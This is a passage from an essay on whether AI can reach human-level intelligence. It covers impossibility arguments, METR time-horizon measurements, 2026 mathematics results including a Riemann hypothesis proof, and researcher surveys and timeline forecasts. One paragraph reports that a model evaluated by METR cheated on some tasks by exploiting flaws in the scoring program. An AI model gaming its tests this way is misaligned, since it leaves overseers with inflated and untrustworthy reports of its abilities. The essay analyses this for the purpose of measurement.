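Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests built from new material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences they were not trained on. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against this, although OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games.

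### A proof that learning is intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like program is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever supply them.

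They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She draws examples from a distribution 𝒟, each pairing a situation *s*, written as *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, those in the set *Bₛ* are human-like in situation *s*. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

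Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may be small but must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 5 behaviours in 100 would be human-like, the program has to succeed slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They made the requirement this weak because a task that is intractable even under it should be harder still in real life.

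The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In this problem, you are given strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, on the standard assumption that certain famously hard problems have no fast solution.

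Suppose Dr Ingenia did have a fast method. You could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the program it produced on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. You could then tell whether a perfect program existed by checking whether the best of these programs beat chance. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

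In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found that the weak point in van Rooij and colleagues' proof is how it defines 𝒟. They describe 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate examples from. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable ones.

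He illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof works unchanged and would show that no program can learn to label those pictures, but programs have done so successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that even learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method that favours the right kinds of pattern can do well on structured data even though it would fail on arbitrary data. To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn despite its structure. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn.

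The theorem is about machines that behave like people, but a machine can outperform people without behaving like them. Chess programs, for example, beat the best human players using moves that no grandmaster would play.

### Intelligence as a place in human practices

Fenoglio thinks that searching for intelligence inside the machine is a category mistake. Drawing on Wittgenstein and later philosophers, he argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment, which other people can challenge, ask you to justify and hold you to. In his view, a language model produces sentences but takes on no commitments. Only people judge whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output has no practical standing until somebody takes it up. If a doctor follows a chatbot's bad advice, for example, the doctor has to explain herself to the patient's family.

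*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) also treats being answerable to others as part of thinking, but applies the same criterion to people and machines. On this view, a model that writes both a criticism and the reply to it only appears accountable. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the errors and revises its work does show another feature of intelligence, learning from failed attempts.

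If Fenoglio is right, a machine could outperform every human scientist and still not be intelligent in his sense, because he says that the asymmetry holds however capable the system becomes. No test result could therefore count against his argument. Nor can the argument be used to predict test results, so it gives people who worry about what machines will do no reason to worry less.

His claim that outputs depend on human uptake also fits chatbots much better than agents. When an agent sends a bank's computer a command to transfer money, the computer carries it out, and the money may be gone before anyone has interpreted the command. People still decide afterwards whether to call it theft or a malfunction, and whom to blame. His argument is useful on the question of blame, because if responsibility cannot pass to a machine, the law should not let a company blame its AI. He leaves open whether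 future institutions could give artificial systems a standing of their own.

### Which arguments matter for governance?

A government worried about unemployment, cyberattacks or machines that people cannot switch off needs to know what machines will be able to do. All of those problems remain even if Searle is right that machines understand nothing. Whether machines have experiences does, however, matter a great deal in deciding whether the law should protect them.

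The arguments from Gödel, Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues are each meant to show a limit on what machines can do. In my view, none establishes a limit that a government could rely on. Even a sound proof of such a limit would not remove the dangers of less capable systems. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models are very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output, so a criminal gang that did this could use them effectively too.

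The impossibility arguments fail, but we can infer very little from that about when human-level AI might arrive. Chalmers's argument would still hold if it took another two hundred years, so anyone deciding whether to prepare now has to look at the machines that already exist.

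## How close do present systems come?

In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. In the same month, researchers who had asked leading models to design new tests for AI systems reported that none of the designs was useful. This unevenness makes it hard to say how close present systems come to human level.

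### How long a task can a model finish?

Perhaps the most widely quoted measure of progress is the time horizon, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, regardless of the model's speed.

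1. Staff assemble tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The model attempts each task several times, as an agent with tools.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

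The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon is therefore nowhere near reliable at 16-hour jobs, though it can do some that are much longer.

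GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR has few tasks that long. In the original study, human testers had at most eight hours per task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

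The choice of tasks also affects the results for shorter horizons. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If he is right, some of the early growth in time horizons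 was less impressive than it looked, and the later growth was more impressive.

A different problem arises when a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the score depended on how it counted such attempts. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, of which eight succeed honestly, six succeed by cheating and six fail. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success, so the counting rule determines whether the model passes the 50 per cent line. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging usefulness, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly.

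METR tried to extend its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using tasks that it estimated would take people far longer and some more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that the models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

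### The mathematics results of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge research mathematicians. The best AI score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is much too large to be due to the corrections.

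These problems had known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on problems that nobody had solved. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, with one main result per group. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it published a main result for fewer than one in ten. The average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot.

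*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, without a mathematician guiding the model. Three of the 722 manuscripts have since been withdrawn, all from the part without computer-checked proofs. A human researcher who solved even a few of these problems would have had a distinguished career. But the model failed at more than 90 per cent of what it tried, and mathematicians could use its output only because they could tell the successes from the failures.

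### What happened with the Riemann hypothesis?

Companies announced three results related to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and press reports sometimes confuse them. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero), which determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected frequency. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below 10²⁴ is off by at most about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

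In August, Claude made progress on a related problem, but Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that AI had not solved the problem.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this confines the zeros to a strip between 1/8 and 7/8. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) points out that this falls short of the full hypothesis, which puts them on a line. In the example above, the weaker hypothesis would permit an error of about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full one. The proof was still an enormous advance, because mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a margin that grew thinner further up the strip. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences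 of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, made with an internal version of Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. He also claimed a proof of a generalised version, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

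A formal proof can mislead if it proves a subtly easier statement, relies on an extra assumption or exploits a bug in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed the first problem by using two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have formal proofs showing that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

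The November result is therefore a verified proof of the hypothesis itself. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities reported checking that the code stated the right problem and named the tools they used, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* claims that no outsider had reported such a check. The reported length of 250,000 pages comes from a joke for which Alpöge apologised, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, but some newspapers repeat it as fact.

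Acceptance by mathematicians will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment "of enormous historic significance" and expects that reaching human understanding will be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require publication, at least two more years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It has not decided whether to award the prize. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study.

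The proof was also partly human work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that he chose the approach, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Choosing a promising approach is a large part of research, and here an expert did it. But the October results show that a model can sometimes prove important theorems with much less direction.

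Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people may remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans at arguably their most difficult mental work. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng does not think that generating the proof was mathematics at all. Quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she likens it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection matters if the purpose is human understanding, but much less for judging what machines can do, because AI still produced the proof.

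### How do the systems do at ordinary research and software work?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a researcher's whole job by giving AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the original authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their question. But METR found something similar in November, when its researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

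OpenAI's own records show that agents also usually needed human help to succeed at longer tasks. The company reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure does not measure how much of the work the agents did, because an intervention might be a small correction or a rescue.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the popular charts. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models can handle much shorter stretches of it. On OpenAI's internal measure, the length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results predicted.

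Workplace data have biases too, because employees choose what to give an agent and will probably try harder tasks as the models improve. The success rate for tasks of a given length could then stay flat even as the models' ability rises. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence of how much work people can hand over today than of how quickly the models are improving.

A similar gap appears in software production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. One possible explanation is that the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, limits the gain. Suppose that writing code makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and that AI makes only this part 2.8 times as fast, in line with the 180 per cent rise. A release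 then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the time it used to, which allows 30 per cent more releases. This calculation doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that a large improvement in one part of a job can produce a modest improvement overall.

### Why can test scores and usefulness diverge?

How close present systems come depends largely on how easily somebody can check their work. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 95 per cent for k = 300. If a program such as Lean rejects the bad proofs, a model that is wrong 99 times in 100 becomes a good source of theorems. A model with the same success rate at writing business plans would be nearly useless if nobody could tell which of its 300 plans was the good one. Real attempts are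 not fully independent, so repetition helps less than in this example.

How easily work can be checked also affects training. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Rewarding a wise choice of research direction is much harder, because the choice may take two years to produce results and may fail for unrelated reasons. Benchmark designers face the same difficulty, so their tests tend to contain the kinds of task that training works best on.

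In ordinary work, people must also explain a task and inspect the result. Suppose a task would take an employee T hours. She spends b hours briefing an agent and c hours checking its work, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If she does the whole task herself whenever it fails, the expected saving is

pT − b − c.

If a worker gives an AI agent an eight-hour task that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing correctly, and spends half an hour briefing it and two and a half hours checking its work, she saves one hour on average. If checking takes four hours, she loses half an hour on average. A higher test score raises the chance of success but may not reduce the time spent on briefing and checking. Both often take a long time in a workplace, because the agent lacks background that colleagues share and a plausible mistake can be hard to spot.

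The test results still reflect real abilities. The skills that tests measure well may be more useful for breaking into computers than for running an office, because a criminal needs only one successful attack and can usually tell whether it worked. An official who looked only at productivity figures could easily underestimate the danger.

### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, which a young child learns about mostly by watching and touching things. He also argues that an intelligent system needs a "world model" to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. He wants to train systems to make such predictions from video and other sensory data.

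LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate. If each piece of text has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n pieces has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of still being correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 37 per cent for 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model can never recover from an error. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the mistake, and a 17-million-line proof would have been impossible if no mistake could be corrected. The argument still holds to some extent where the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. Success in mathematics also does little to answer LeCun's point about the physical world, because a proof requires no knowledge of how a cup behaves when it falls.

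Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that neural networks generalise well near their training data but unreliably further away, and that this is why language models state falsehoods fluently and fail at unusual variations of familiar problems. He recommends combining them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Recent results count against the prediction that language models would stall, but they count less against Marcus's view than they seem to, because a model that writes proofs for Lean to check is rather like such a hybrid. Lean applies explicit rules, so the model does not have to be reliable.

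Many in their field shared LeCun's and Marcus's doubts. In a survey of 475 respondents published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Since then, models have beaten FrontierMath's hardest tier and settled problems that experts expected to stay open for decades. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

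The majority may still be right, because the survey question was about AGI, and a system can prove theorems without being able to learn a job. Developers have also done more than make the same models larger. They now rely heavily on rewarding success at checkable tasks and on giving models tools, and it is unclear whether that counts as scaling current approaches. Still, the results make it unwise to use the survey to predict what the next systems will be unable to do.

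### Is human-level AI already here?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence means competence across many fields, with reasonable depth in each, and does not require a humanlike way of thinking. They consider it unfair to demand perfection or mastery of every subject from a machine, because no person has either.

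This is a good reply to critics who collect a model's silly mistakes, because people make silly mistakes too. It is less convincing against the failures described above. Ordinary employees and researchers learn from experience and judge which questions are worth asking, so expecting a machine to do the same does not set a superhuman standard. People who care mainly about breadth of knowledge and reasoning can reasonably say that AI has reached human level, but those who want a replacement for a colleague can reasonably disagree.

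### What would show that the gap had closed?

Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues would give better evidence if it used a hundred research questions, chosen in advance, and judges who did not know whether a person or a machine had written each paper. Another perfect score on a mathematics test would add little. If the judges accepted the machines' papers about as often as those of experienced researchers, the claim that present systems lack research judgement would be much weaker. METR has a simpler test, which is whether its own researchers start using evaluations that models have designed.

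To test an agent on ordinary work, an employer could give it an unfamiliar job for six months, with the same training and supervision as a new employee. The agent would have to learn from its first month and need less help by the sixth. The employer should count the hours people spent briefing the agent and checking and repairing its work, and should report every trial, including the failures. Across the economy, one would expect software releases and use to rise along with the amount of code, instead of lagging far behind it.

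## When do forecasters expect it, and how good are such forecasts?

In a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every human job by 2098, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Two months later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* by the blogger thezvi. The two groups forecast different milestones by different methods, so readers need to know how each date was produced to interpret it.

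### Surveys of AI researchers

In an early survey, run in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI under their less demanding definition, matching a typical human in most professions. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The sample was a weak point because 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on AGI, and people who attend such conferences usually think AGI is possible. Respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050 for a 50 per cent chance, ten years later than the whole group.

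AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts by hand. It used two of these venues in the early rounds and has used six since 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the results of the first three rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Portfolio gives those of the fourth.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
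|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012/13 | 170 | 2040, on an easier definition | No such question |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To combine the answers into a single date, Grace and colleagues take three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. They fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. Then they average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If four researchers give chances of 10, 20, 80 and 90 per cent for some year, the average is 50 per cent, although none of them thinks the odds are even. The combined date therefore doesn't show how widely opinions vary. It was more precise in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because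 they had come to agree.

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, while researchers were building the first large language models. It then moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out. Researchers could have read about the underlying methods well before that, so I suspect many changed their minds because of a striking product rather than a scientific result.

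AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, before nearly all of the mathematical results that have since changed opinions. It received replies from about 10 per cent of the 19,874 addresses. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. These researchers know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most money at stake.

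### Why does the wording move the date by decades?

Since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. For any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The 2023 answers badly violate this. Respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, but for FAOL the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. A similar gap appears in every round, and in 2024 it was still 56 years.

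Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the FAOL question had also just estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may bring obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not.

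A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups is very unlikely to explain the twofold gap.

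They also used an indirect method, asking researchers how far their own field had come towards human level since they started working in it. If a field has covered half the distance in ten years, it needs ten more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is fairly close to the combined HLMI forecast and far from the FAOL one. This gives some reason to trust the HLMI answers more. But 60 per cent of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, so a constant pace is a doubtful assumption.

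### How likely do researchers think a disaster is?

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with median answers of 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Even so, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

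By December 2024, researchers' median answer to the general version of the extinction question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was about 18 per cent. As Portfolio stresses, the question covers more than extinction, so the 18 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that humanity will die out.

Worried people may be more willing to fill in such a survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that the median was the same, 5 per cent, among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans.

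That is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result. But it also means that much of the figure comes from people who had barely considered the subject, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. I think they are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

People chosen for skill at forecasting have given much lower numbers. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-term questions about world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3 per cent. Nobody can yet check whether the superforecasters' greater knowledge of probability matters more here than the experts' greater knowledge of AI.

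Other figures should also be read carefully. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. One of the more alarming estimates comes from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at about half. He gave it in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, which SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

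*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent of respondents told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions are too different to measure the change.

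### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, questions a standing panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as an attempt to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and score each person's forecasts once the outcomes are known.

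There is no agreed test for AGI, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will conclude, but the results are easy to misread. One question offered several scenarios for AI in 2030. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario fitted best, and the institute at first reported this figure as if it were the scenario's probability. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could give the 23 per cent forecast and still be almost certain that the rapid scenario would not happen.

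*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

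Newspapers tend to omit the assumption that AGI will arrive before 2100. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it will, and an even chance that an arrival before 2100 comes by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. This is approximate, because a panel's medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities would. But without the assumption, the panel's date for even odds must be later than 2050.

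Anyone can submit forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them. Each question has written rules for how it will be settled. To count as the "first general AI system", a single system must pass a long Turing test with expert judges, do well on written examinations, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. A system that could do any desk job but could not control a robot would fail. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for when such a system will arrive fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By late July 2026 it had risen to October 2032, while the forecast for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robotics, was August 2028. These forecasts were made before the evidence that led many forecasters to change their estimates in November.

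### Building a model of the date

Some forecasters split the question into parts they can estimate separately. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and how much computation developers would be able to afford each year. The forecast date is the first year they can afford enough.

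Nobody knows how much computation is enough, so Cotra used biology as a guide. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. She used that total as one anchor. Another was a rough total of the operations performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Most of her other anchors lay between these two, and she gave each anchor a weight.

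The forecast depends heavily on the anchor. Suppose developers can use 10²⁷ operations today and the effective amount, counting better methods, grows tenfold every two years. They would reach a requirement of 10³⁵ in 16 years, but a requirement of 10³⁰ in only six. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations several years ago without building a transformative system, so the lowest anchor, taken literally, was too low.

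Cotra's model gave a median of 2052, but by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Grace and colleagues list other models with medians of 2064, after 2100 and, in one case, after the year 3000. A model makes assumptions easier to criticise, but the modeller still has to choose them, and different choices led to medians about a thousand years apart.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on more recent evidence. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more effective computation reaching that point would require. The project thinks automating coding would speed up the research needed to automate other kinds of work.

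The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI in the years leading up to it. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had an earlier median for the Automated Coder, late 2029, and by April 2026 he had brought it forward to mid-2028. In August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines.

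On 5 November, METR published an investigation of AI research inside Anthropic that caused the next large change in forecasts. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own benchmark index at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

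This is a large change to base mainly on one report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own caveats: the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public cannot check the reasoning. Yet the report was the best outside look anyone had had at a company's internal progress, and it would have been odd to ignore it. Thezvi, who had already shortened his own timelines, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below half.

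### Extending a trend line

The simplest method is to take the time horizon and assume that it will keep doubling. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at least 16 hours, can serve as the starting point. A year of 2,000 working hours has about 167 hours in each month. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

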